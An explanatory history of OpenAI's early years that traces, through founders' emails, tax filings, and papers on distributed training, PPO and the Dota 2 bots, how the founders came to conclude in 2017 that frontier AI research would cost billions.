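# How OpenAI concluded in 2017 that frontier AI research would cost billions

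## OpenAI's founding and the billion-dollar pledge, 2015–2016

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders announced that backers had committed $1 billion. Less than two years later, the founders had decided that the computers they needed would cost billions of dollars, more than they expected donors to give, and started looking for a way to take investors' money. Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued in 2024 over what OpenAI became. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial.

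The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in chronological order. They are the best evidence of what the founders believed at the time, but the two sides of the lawsuit chose which emails to release, and some passages are redacted.

### The founders and their worry about Google

In 2015 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a Silicon Valley firm that gives startups a small investment and a lot of advice in return for shares. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Greg Brockman had just left the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, the scientist of the four, had studied under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. He helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program whose success led much of the field to adopt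 neural networks, and then joined Google.

The plan for OpenAI was also a response to Google, which in 2014 had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that openly aimed to build a machine with general intelligence. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. A month later, the plan was to start with seven to ten people and build "the first general AI". People in the field now mostly call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

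Musk seems to have feared DeepMind more than Altman did. In February 2016 he told the others that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told a jury OpenAI had started as a nonprofit because he did not want companies like Google to be the only ones controlling the technology.

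### What a nonprofit can offer its funders

On 20 November 2015, Altman described a Delaware nonprofit with Musk, Sutskever and himself on its board. Musk replied that a "standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better (a C corp is an ordinary American company that issues shares). He thought a nonprofit salary topped up with YC stock would muddle people's incentives.

The founders went ahead with the nonprofit anyway. The founding certificate, dated 8 December 2015 and attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the California attorney general, sets up a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The corporation has no capital stock, and none of its income or assets may benefit any private person. If it closes, any assets left after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to a government.

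An investor in a company gets shares, which may pay dividends or rise in value. A donor to OpenAI, Inc. got no shares and no financial return, however well the research went. The donor did get a tax deduction, since ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page lists gifts to the organisation as deductible. For someone who pays tax at 40%, a fully deductible gift of $10 million costs about $6 million.

OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman among its assets, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The application also stated that OpenAI did not plan any role in developing commercial products. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to sell, and without products it would have to rely on gifts and loans. Whether that was a sensible way to fund AGI depended on how much AGI would cost to build, and in 2015 nobody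 had a serious estimate.

### How $100 million became $1 billion

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to a post OpenAI published in response to Musk's lawsuit (OpenAI, 2024). An email from the time supports OpenAI's account. On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk replied that evening that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He thought they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

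The billion was ten times the existing plan, and Musk justified it by how the smaller number would sound. In the published emails from those weeks, nobody derives the figure from a research budget. This looks less frivolous given that the founders were trying to impress researchers they hoped to hire. Musk wrote to Altman on 8 December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and a researcher with an offer from Google would presumably want some sign that the new laboratory could keep paying salaries.

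In its launch post on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) named nine funders. Six were people: Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the YC co-founder Jessica Livingston and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The other three were the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys and YC's research arm, YC Research. "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion," OpenAI wrote, though it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money over the next few years. It did not specify how much each funder had committed or when they would pay.

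Steven Levy, who covered the launch for the online magazine Backchannel, likewise wrote that the funders had "collectively pledged" more than a billion dollars, to be paid over a long period, in a passage reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Open AI* page. Some of the planned support was not cash. OpenAI later listed the same six people as sponsors on its website and separately thanked companies that had donated access to their products.

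Press reports from the 2026 trial often describe the pledge differently. Bloomberg Government wrote that OpenAI said, when it announced its launch, that Musk had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion, but the launch post does not say that. Another Bloomberg Government report, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, also refers to the $1 billion that Musk "initially pledged".

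It is easy to see where the idea comes from, because Musk's private email went a good deal further than the public announcement. A promise to cover whatever others do not provide costs nothing if the others pay in full, and costs the whole billion if none of them pays at all. Musk accepted something close to this reading in court. "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," he testified, in an entry from The Verge's trial coverage that appears in TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). The documents therefore show a joint public commitment by nine funders, with one man's private guarantee behind it. (Musk in fact gave about $38 million, by the account of Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.)

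OpenAI's tax return for 2016, which the website Siviq republishes, suggests that OpenAI's bookkeepers did not regard the billion dollars as money that anybody owed. OpenAI used accrual accounting, under which a charity normally records an unconditional promise of money as an asset even before the money arrives, but the amount listed for pledges and grants receivable is zero. The accounts were unaudited, so this is only weak evidence.

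### What the founders thought computers were worth

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, researchers have it attempt a task, measure its error, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The whole process, from the untrained network to the finished one, is called a training run.

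A training run consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, many of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw video games, can do thousands of these calculations at once, so they became the usual hardware for training. Researchers call this processing power, and the machines that supply it, compute. A laboratory can buy GPUs or rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, and it can link many of them into a cluster.

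In early 2016 Sutskever did not think compute was OpenAI's main obstacle. On 19 February Musk wrote to the group that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and that linking many neural networks together sounded like at least a key part of the answer. Sutskever replied ten hours later that solving concepts would not be enough, because several other problems remained: learning from unlabelled data, applying what a system learned on one task to another, and continuing to learn over a lifetime. He added that work on language was also going badly.

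Sutskever then wrote, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that computers might be too slow as well, "but we can't tell". He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters helped and were well worth getting but played "a less important role".

The bracket shows that Sutskever had not ruled out the view he would argue for in the summer of 2017. Still, the ranking clearly favoured spending on people. It also made the nonprofit look like a reasonable choice, since a group of rich donors can pay for a few dozen very good researchers if they are the scarce resource.

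### The contest for researchers

Good researchers were expensive, and competitors reacted quickly. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He asked whether Musk minded if he raised everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave each member of the founding team, originally hired at $175,000, another $100,000 and asked them in return to personally promise to ignore all counteroffers.

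In an email of 21 February 2016, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman described what competitors were paying for AI talent. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of OpenAI's founding team, about $1.25 million a year. It was paying Andrew Tulloch, an engineer OpenAI wanted, $800,000 a year, much of it in stock. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered one of the two best scientists OpenAI had yet to hire, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI was offering new hires a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000.

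As a charity, OpenAI had no stock of its own to offer, so it let recruits take their bonus as equity in YC or SpaceX. Brockman assumed that YC stock could not be sold for eight years and discounted its value by 20% for each year. By his calculation, a $125,000 bonus would buy stock eventually worth about $750,000. He admitted that this "sounds a lot more impressive" and that the stock was hard to value exactly. He also asked whether to hold firm if candidates tried to negotiate. Musk told him to go higher, because without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind."

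OpenAI did pay more, at least to its top researchers. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, found from OpenAI's tax return that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Goodfellow more than $800,000 although he joined only in March. Both figures include signing bonuses. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers several times larger. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months.

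### Microsoft's offer

On 16 September 2016 Altman forwarded Musk a draft agreement with Microsoft for cloud computing. Over three years, Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing at list price through its Azure service, and OpenAI would pay $10 million for it. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference at the end of the term.

In exchange for the discount, OpenAI was to try out several Microsoft products, including CNTK, the company's software for training neural networks, and "evangelize" them to other researchers and developers. Altman was to appear with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a company event. Musk replied half an hour later that reading this had made him feel nauseous. He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time, but he wanted no contract and no promotion. Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop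 the offending section. He explained the contract by saying that OpenAI had originally just wanted donated spare capacity, "but the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available."

Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller passed on a new version. Microsoft would now do the deal "for a full $50m". OpenAI would not have to evangelize, only make a good-faith effort at its sole discretion, and either side could leave at any time. It is unclear from the email whether OpenAI would still pay anything. The $50 million equals the difference between the list price and the payment in the first draft, so the subsidy may not have changed. Musk agreed on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in "active messaging", and said that not looking like a marketing tool would be worth far more than $50 million. He was probably exaggerating, but it seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI would have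 made the same joke a year later.

Microsoft still publicized the deal. *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016), published on 15 November, announced that OpenAI had chosen Azure as its primary cloud platform and credited the choice to Microsoft's research and commitment to AI. On the same day, OpenAI (2016) called "more and faster computers" one of the most important factors in speeding up its progress, above all for newer methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. This was a more favorable view of hardware than Sutskever's in February. But a post announcing a deal with a computer supplier is bound to praise computers, so the team's wish for guaranteed capacity is better evidence that opinion inside OpenAI had started to change.

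### The accounts at the end of 2016

OpenAI still spent most of its money on staff in 2016, when it employed 52 people over the year. Salaries and benefits took $7.1 million of its $11.2 million in spending, or 63%, while cloud computing took $2.3 million, or 21%. Sutskever's pay alone was about four-fifths of the cloud bill. All the equipment OpenAI owned had cost less than $600,000. These figures may understate how much computing the researchers used, since free or discounted machine time might not be recorded as spending.

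The Microsoft deal would not have changed OpenAI's spending much. Under the first draft's terms, OpenAI would have paid $3.3 million a year, less than half its 2016 payroll, for computing with a list price of $20 million a year. At the 2016 rate of spending, Altman and Brockman's original $100 million would have lasted almost nine years, and the announced $1 billion almost 90 years.

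## How larger training runs became possible, 2016–2017

The easy way for a laboratory to use more computers is to run more experiments. A researcher with 100 machines can train 100 versions of a network at once, one on each, and the machines never have to communicate. But if one version takes three months to train on one machine, the researcher still waits three months for the first result.

Sutskever wrote to Musk on 12 June 2017, in an email OpenAI later published, that a large cluster used to help its owner run more experiments but not a single large experiment quickly, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. He was exaggerating slightly. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's 2018 post on the computing used for well-known AI results, estimates that most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and that large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Returns diminished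 as researchers added GPUs, though, so there was little point in using many more.

### Splitting one run across many GPUs

The usual way to spread a single training run over many GPUs is data parallelism. Training goes through the examples in groups, called batches. For each batch, the computer works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The full list of these numbers, one for every parameter, is the gradient. With several GPUs, one step of training goes like this:

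1. Every GPU starts with an identical copy of the network.
2. The system splits the batch into equal shares, one for each GPU.
3. Each GPU computes the average gradient over its own share.
4. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every GPU makes the same update to its copy, and the next batch begins.

For *k* GPUs, the update is

*w*(new) = *w* − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*

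where *w* stands for the parameters, *g*₁ is the gradient from the first GPU, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose that four GPUs get 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 for some parameter. The average is 0.3, so with a learning rate of 0.1 every copy lowers that parameter by 0.03. A single GPU working through the whole batch would make essentially the same update, but it would take about four times as long.

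### Network traffic and large batches

Exchanging the gradients takes a lot of network bandwidth. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) calculated the traffic for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million parameters, in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*. At four bytes per parameter, its gradient takes up 100 megabytes, and averaging it across servers means moving about twice that. A GPU computes the gradient in about an eighth of a second, so the network has to carry about 13 gigabits per second to keep up, or 15 with overhead. Their servers at Facebook had 50-gigabit connections, but on a 10-gigabit network the GPUs would have spent part of every step waiting.

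The Facebook team also had the servers do much of their communication while the GPUs were still calculating. A network computes its gradient one layer at a time, starting from the last, so the servers can average the gradients for later layers while the GPUs work on earlier ones. The speed of the exchange also depends on how the servers pass data to each other. With 32 servers, passing data around a ring takes 62 steps, while swapping halves of the data in pairs takes 10 and ran three times as fast.

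Batch size also limited training on many GPUs, even when the connections between them were fast. If 256 GPUs share a batch of 256 images, each gets one image and has very little to compute between exchanges of gradients. To keep the GPUs busy, the batch has to grow with the cluster, but large batches seemed to produce worse networks. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar and colleagues found that networks trained with large batches could do as much as 5% worse on new data. They argued that small batches give noisy gradients, and that the noise pushes a network out of narrow solutions, which fit the training examples but work badly on anything else.

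*Train longer, generalize better* (May 2017) gave a different explanation. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the paper argued that large batches did worse because the networks received fewer updates, and that more updates could close the gap. But extra updates take extra time, so this remedy would lose some of the speed that the cluster was supposed to provide.

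### ImageNet in one hour

A month later Goyal and colleagues showed that training could keep both the speed and the accuracy on one important task, sorting photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 categories. ImageNet had about 1.28 million training images, and every run went through all of them 90 times. One of the nine authors was Andrew Tulloch, the Facebook engineer OpenAI had wanted to hire in 2016.

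In the baseline run, eight GPUs processed 32 images each per update, for a batch of 256, and training took 29 hours. The large run used 256 GPUs, also with 32 images each, for a batch of 8,192, and took one hour. The baseline needed 5,000 updates to go through the collection once, while the large run needed about 156. Since an update took nearly as long on eight GPUs as on 256, almost all of the speedup came from making fewer updates.

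With 32 times fewer updates, each one has to move the network further, so the team multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient barely changes over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long ends up in roughly the same place. That assumption fails early in training, when the network is changing fast, so they started with the small learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes through the data, which they called warmup.

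They trained each version five times and compared average error rates. The baseline got 23.60% of test images wrong and the large-batch version 23.74%, a difference about the same size as the random variation between runs. The large-batch error rose to 24.84% without warmup and to 41.67% with the old learning rate. At least on ImageNet, then, large batches had hurt accuracy mostly because of poor settings.

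The method worked only up to a certain batch size. At a batch of 16,384 the error rose to 24.79%, and beyond 65,536 training failed altogether. The team tried a dataset about five times larger and found that the limit hardly changed. A reader in the summer of 2017 could reasonably conclude that one training run could use hundreds of GPUs, but not that it could use any number a laboratory could afford.

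### What 100 machines can buy

The Facebook system scaled from eight GPUs to 256 with about 90% efficiency, meaning that it got about 90% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would have given. At the same efficiency, a training run that takes 100 days on one machine would take about 27 hours on 100 machines. It would use 111 machine-days instead of 100, so a laboratory that rents its machines by the day would pay 11% more.

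A rival laboratory with only one machine would wait 100 days for a result. Previously, the richer laboratory would have waited just as long, but would then have had 100 results instead of one. Now it gets its first result the next day, and in 100 days it can run 90 experiments in sequence, using each result to correct mistakes and plan the next experiment. Alternatively, it can spend the 100 days on a single run 90 times as large, which would take the rival almost 25 years.

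Data parallelism therefore made money matter more. A laboratory with clever researchers but little money could manage with fewer experiments, but it could not wait 25 years. The arithmetic depends on the efficiency holding steady, and it may fall for networks with more parameters because they have more gradient data to send.

### Google's search for better networks

Meanwhile, Google had found a way to use a huge cluster while mostly avoiding these problems. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller proposed a design for an image classifier, and the system trained that classifier for 50 passes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The classifier's accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller learned to propose better designs.

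The system trained 800 designs at a time on 800 GPUs. After it had trained 12,800 designs, Zoph and Le enlarged and tuned the best one, which reached an error rate of 3.65%. The most comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, and another human design had 3.46%, so the search roughly matched the human experts.

Each of the 12,800 networks was small and trained separately, as in the old way of using a cluster. But the results all fed back into one controller, so the search was also a single, very large experiment. OpenAI put its compute at 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 10²⁰ operations.) A large ImageNet classifier of the usual kind took 0.117 petaflop/s-days, so the search used roughly 200 times as much.

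Sutskever probably had this search in mind in July 2017, when he wrote that Google had used "two orders of magnitude more compute than is typical" to optimize a classifier. He did not name the paper, but he dated it to earlier that year. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) fits that date better. It evolved a population of 1,000 network designs on 250 machines by comparing two designs at random, discarding the worse one and copying the better one with a random change. Its best network reached 94.6% accuracy, against 87.3% when selection was random. However, each experiment took only about one petaflop/s-day, so the earlier search better matches the amount of compute he described.

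Such searches soon needed much less computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for a small building block instead of a whole network. This took 500 GPUs four days, whereas the first search had taken 800 GPUs 28 days. The total fell from 22,400 GPU-days to 2,000 (the paper gives the unit as GPU-hours, but the multiplication gives days). The method in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) took less than four hours on one GPU, roughly 10,000 times less GPU time than the 2017 search. A budget for automated design based on the 2016 paper would therefore have been far too high.

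### Evolution strategies at OpenAI

OpenAI had its own evidence by March 2017. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using ordinary processor cores instead of GPUs. Sutskever was one of the five authors.

In this method, each worker makes small random changes to the network's parameters, tries out the altered network and records its score. The system then shifts the parameters in the direction of the changes that scored well:

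θ(new) = θ + α / (*n*σ) × (*F*₁ε₁ + … + *F*ₙεₙ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ε₁ for the first worker's random changes, *F*₁ for its score, *n* for the number of workers, σ for the size of the changes and α for the learning rate. Each worker has all the workers' random numbers in advance, so it can compute the others' changes itself. It therefore only has to send its score, a single number, whereas data parallelism would require it to send a whole gradient. This almost eliminates the network traffic problem.

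The team tested the method by teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. This took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 80 such machines with 1,440 cores, about 66 times faster. The machines were on Amazon's public cloud, with no special networking. On Atari games, 720 processors took about an hour to do roughly as much computing as a day-long run of A3C, an established method. The new method did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

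The main drawback was that the method needed three to ten times as much game experience as A3C to match it on most Atari games. Experience is easy to collect in a simulator but would be hard to collect on a physical robot. The robot-control networks were also tiny, with two layers of 64 units in the main comparisons. Still, Sutskever had seen 80 machines shorten an experiment from overnight to the length of a coffee break. Three months later, he told Musk that clusters could now speed up a single large experiment.

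### What researchers learned after the summer of 2017

All these experiments were about speed or automated design. None measured how much a network generally improves with more data and computing, which a laboratory would want to know before deciding whether to spend billions. Many researchers already believed that bigger was better, and Goyal and colleagues opened their paper with the words "Scale matters."

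The Chinese technology company Baidu published the first broad measurement of how error falls with more training data in December 2017, five months after Sutskever's July email. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading networks for four kinds of task on larger and larger portions of the same data, looking for the best network size each time. This took about 50 years of GPU time. In every case the error followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to the amount of training data raised to a negative exponent. Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not change the exponent.

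The exponents differed a lot between tasks. The last column below follows from them by arithmetic.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times as much |

The figure for words is far outside the range that Hestness and colleagues tested, so it mainly shows how slowly language models were improving. The computing needed grows even faster than the data. In their word-prediction tests, ten times the data required a network about five times as large, which implies roughly 50 times the computing. They did not measure that relationship directly, and researchers did not publish scaling laws for computing until 2020.

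Hestness and colleagues cite earlier hints of steady gains from scale in a 2001 study of language and a 2016 study of speech recognition, whose first author, Dario Amodei, later moved to OpenAI. The founders could therefore have had good reasons to expect such gains. But in the summer of 2017 they had no published law that covered many kinds of task, and none that could be used to estimate how much computing AGI would take.

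Batch size also turned out to be less of a constraint than it had seemed. In November 2017, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) reported training ResNet-50 in 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs and a batch of about 32,000, though the model's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with about 76.3% for Facebook's model. A year later, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) found that the largest useful batch size depends on the task, ranging from tens of thousands of examples for ImageNet to millions for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI expected this limit to keep rising as AI moved on to harder tasks.

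In its 2018 post on the growth of computing, OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little computing. One was the transformer, the network design that most later chatbots use. Google researchers published it in June 2017, the same month as Facebook's paper. OpenAI estimated that training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than training an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

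## The Dota 2 project and the computing it used, 2016–2019

OpenAI's biggest test of what extra computing could do was a program that played the video game Dota 2. The project started in November 2016 and ended in April 2019, when the program beat the world champions at the full game between two teams of five (5v5). In the summer of 2017, when the founders decided they would need billions of dollars, the program could play only a much simpler one-against-one version (1v1). The 5v5 results came too late to influence that decision, but they can be used to check one of the forecasts Sutskever made that summer.

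### Why Dota 2

Each Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). In that time OpenAI's program chooses around 20,000 actions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so it has to guess what its opponents are doing elsewhere. According to OpenAI (2018), a hero has about 1,000 valid actions at a typical moment, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

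Long games are hard to learn from because a decision in the fifth minute may lose the game in the fortieth, and it is hard to tell which of the thousands of actions affected the result. Researchers, including OpenAI's, generally believed that learning such games would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets long-term goals and another chooses actions to achieve them.

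OpenAI explained in 2019 that Dota 2 had appealed to the team because it wanted a problem that existing methods could not solve, so that it would have to invent better ones. The team found instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale."

### The training loop

OpenAI trained the 1v1 and 5v5 bots with versions of the same system. In its final form, which Berner and colleagues describe, it worked like this:

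1. Thousands of ordinary processor (CPU) cores run games in which copies of the current network play each other.
2. At every fourth frame, each game sends its current state to a pool of GPUs, which run the network and return an action for each hero.
3. After about half a minute of play, the game sends a record of the states, actions and rewards to a separate pool of GPUs, the optimisers.
4. Each optimiser computes a gradient from a random sample of these records. The optimisers then update the network together by data parallelism, as in Facebook's ImageNet runs.
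5. After 32 updates the optimisers publish a new version of the network, and the games switch to it.

The games switch to a newer version of the model about once a minute, and training needs records of recent games. In tests on the early part of training, using each record two or three times instead of once made learning about half as fast. Using records that were eight versions, or several minutes, out of date also slowed it considerably. A laboratory therefore has to pay for new games throughout training instead of collecting a large stock once and training on it cheaply for months.

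### Proximal policy optimisation

The optimisers turn game records into updates with a method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in July 2017. PPO uses the older idea of making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. But one batch of games is a noisy sample, and a network that changes too much in response can lose skills it already had.

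Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by removing the reward for large changes. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as large as possible:

*L* = average of min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

Here *r* is the probability the new network gives an action divided by the probability the old network gave it. *A* is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the network had predicted. The clip function keeps *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

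Suppose the old network had a 10% chance of retreating at some point, and retreating worked well, so that *A* is positive. Raising the chance to 12% makes *r* equal to 1.2 and increases *L*. Raising it to 15% doesn't increase *L* further, because the clip function still returns 1.2. If retreating worked badly, lowering the chance below 8% likewise doesn't increase *L* further. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If the chance of a bad action has risen to 15%, the formula uses the full 1.5 instead of 1.2, so lowering the chance still increases *L* and training can correct the mistake.

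On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The tests showed that PPO was stable, but they used tiny networks and so didn't show whether it would work at a large scale. The Dota team also tried other methods, including evolution strategies, but PPO was the first to make any progress.

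After that, the team mostly made the system bigger. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, the team said that scaling up its existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, and that a good engineer was more useful than someone who spent months on exotic models.

### Why self-play turns computing into skill

A network that learns by imitating human games is limited by the number of games available, and it will struggle to get much better than the people who played them. Once it has learned what it can from those games, extra GPUs are of limited use. In self-play, a system learns by playing copies of itself, so more computers produce more games, and the games get better as the system improves.

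The opponent is also always at the right level. A beginner who plays only champions loses every time and finds out very little about which moves were less bad than others. Two equal players each win about half the time, whether they are novices or experts. Sutskever made this argument in the June 2017 email to Musk that OpenAI published, and wrote that self-play gives "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. (The "nothing" is human data. The computers still cost money.)

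Self-play teaches a bot to beat opponents who play as it does, so it can fail against others. OpenAI's first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but struggled against people. The team then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training to expose the bot to a wider range of situations, and it began to beat humans. The 5v5 system also played 20% of its games against older versions of itself, so that it could still counter strategies it no longer used.

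### The 1v1 record in 2017

In the same June email, Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 cores, even though the team was working only on 1v1 with "extremely small" networks. He promised to solve 1v1 within a month, but the dates in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) show that it took two. Ratings here are on the game's own scale, where 15% of players are below 1,500 and 99.99% are below 7,500.

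| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | Tester says he is improving faster than the bot |
| Early June | Tester | 1,500 | Bot wins |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Bot wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Bot barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Pajkatt, professional | 8,500 | Bot wins 2–1 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, professional | 10,000 | Bot wins 10–0 |
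| 10 August | SumaiL, top 1v1 player | 8,300 | Bot wins 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, former world champion | 7,300 | Bot wins 2–0 |

On 12 July Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the bot had beaten its best tester, who was among the top 30 1v1 players in North America. He said people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly", but that every day of training made it stronger and harder to exploit.

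The match against Dendi took place on stage at The International, the game's annual world championship, and that evening Musk called it "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that the bot had gone undefeated that week against players including SumaiL and Arteezy. That was true of the latest version, but SumaiL won two of three games against the previous day's version.

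In three months, the bot went from losing to beginners to beating professionals. OpenAI credited the improvement to new features, better algorithms and larger scale, but did not separate their effects, so the record does not show how much came from computing alone. Some of the improvement came from watching the bot lose. When Pajkatt beat it by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early, the team added that purchase to the list the bot trained with.

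### How much 1v1 simplified the game

The bot played 1v1, a small part of Dota 2, though OpenAI stressed that it did so under standard tournament rules without simplifications. In 1v1, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying one tower (Synced, 2018), and there are no teammates to coordinate with. The day after the match, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that the bot most likely knew how to play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, against another Shadow Fiend. The full game has more than 100 heroes.

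People wrote the lists of items the bot could buy, and the team separately trained its opening manoeuvre, in which a hero slows down its own side's soldiers. The bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, while a person typically takes about 250 to react to something they see. OpenAI acknowledged that such advantages matter most in 1v1.

Visitors to The International then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found several ways to beat it. One was to get the computer-controlled soldiers to chase a hero around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. Another was to buy two cheap items that made a hero faster and score an early kill. A few very skilled players won by hitting the bot with several spells at the start. OpenAI thought that adding these situations to training would fix the weaknesses in 1v1, but that 5v5 would need a system that could cope with situations it had never seen.

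Even so, the result made the team more ambitious. Jonathan Raiman, a team member, told Synced that this was when people started saying they might be able to do the full game one day.

### Testing the forecast for 5v5

In June 2017, Sutskever predicted that 5v5 would take fewer experiments than the team was running on 1v1, but that each would be at least ten times larger. OpenAI's estimates of the total computation in each training run, in petaflop/s-days, can be used to check the predicted increase in size.

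When OpenAI knows enough about a network, it counts the additions and multiplications in each training step and multiplies by the number of steps. Otherwise it multiplies the number of GPUs by their top speed, the days of training and the share of that speed they probably achieved, usually a third. AlexNet, for example, trained on two GPUs for about five and a half days:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

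OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of two or three. OpenAI (2018) published the first three figures below for the Dota bots, and Berner and colleagues published the other two. The values in the last column are calculated by division.

| System | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of the 1v1 bot |
|---|---|---|
| 1v1 bot, 2017 | 8 | 1 |
| 5v5 bot that beat amateurs, June 2018 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 5v5 bot that beat former professionals, August 2018 | 35 | 4.4 |
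| 5v5 bot that beat the world champions, April 2019 | 770 | 96 |
| 5v5 bot retrained from the beginning, 2019 | 150 | 19 |

OpenAI revised both 2018 figures in April 2019 (the June figure was originally 40), so small differences between rows do not mean much.

The June 2018 bot seems to contradict the forecast, because it played well but took hardly more work to train than the 1v1 bot. It won all its games against a team of employees of Valve, the game's maker, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team in the top 1% of players. However, it played with restrictions on heroes and items, and it was much weaker than the best human teams.

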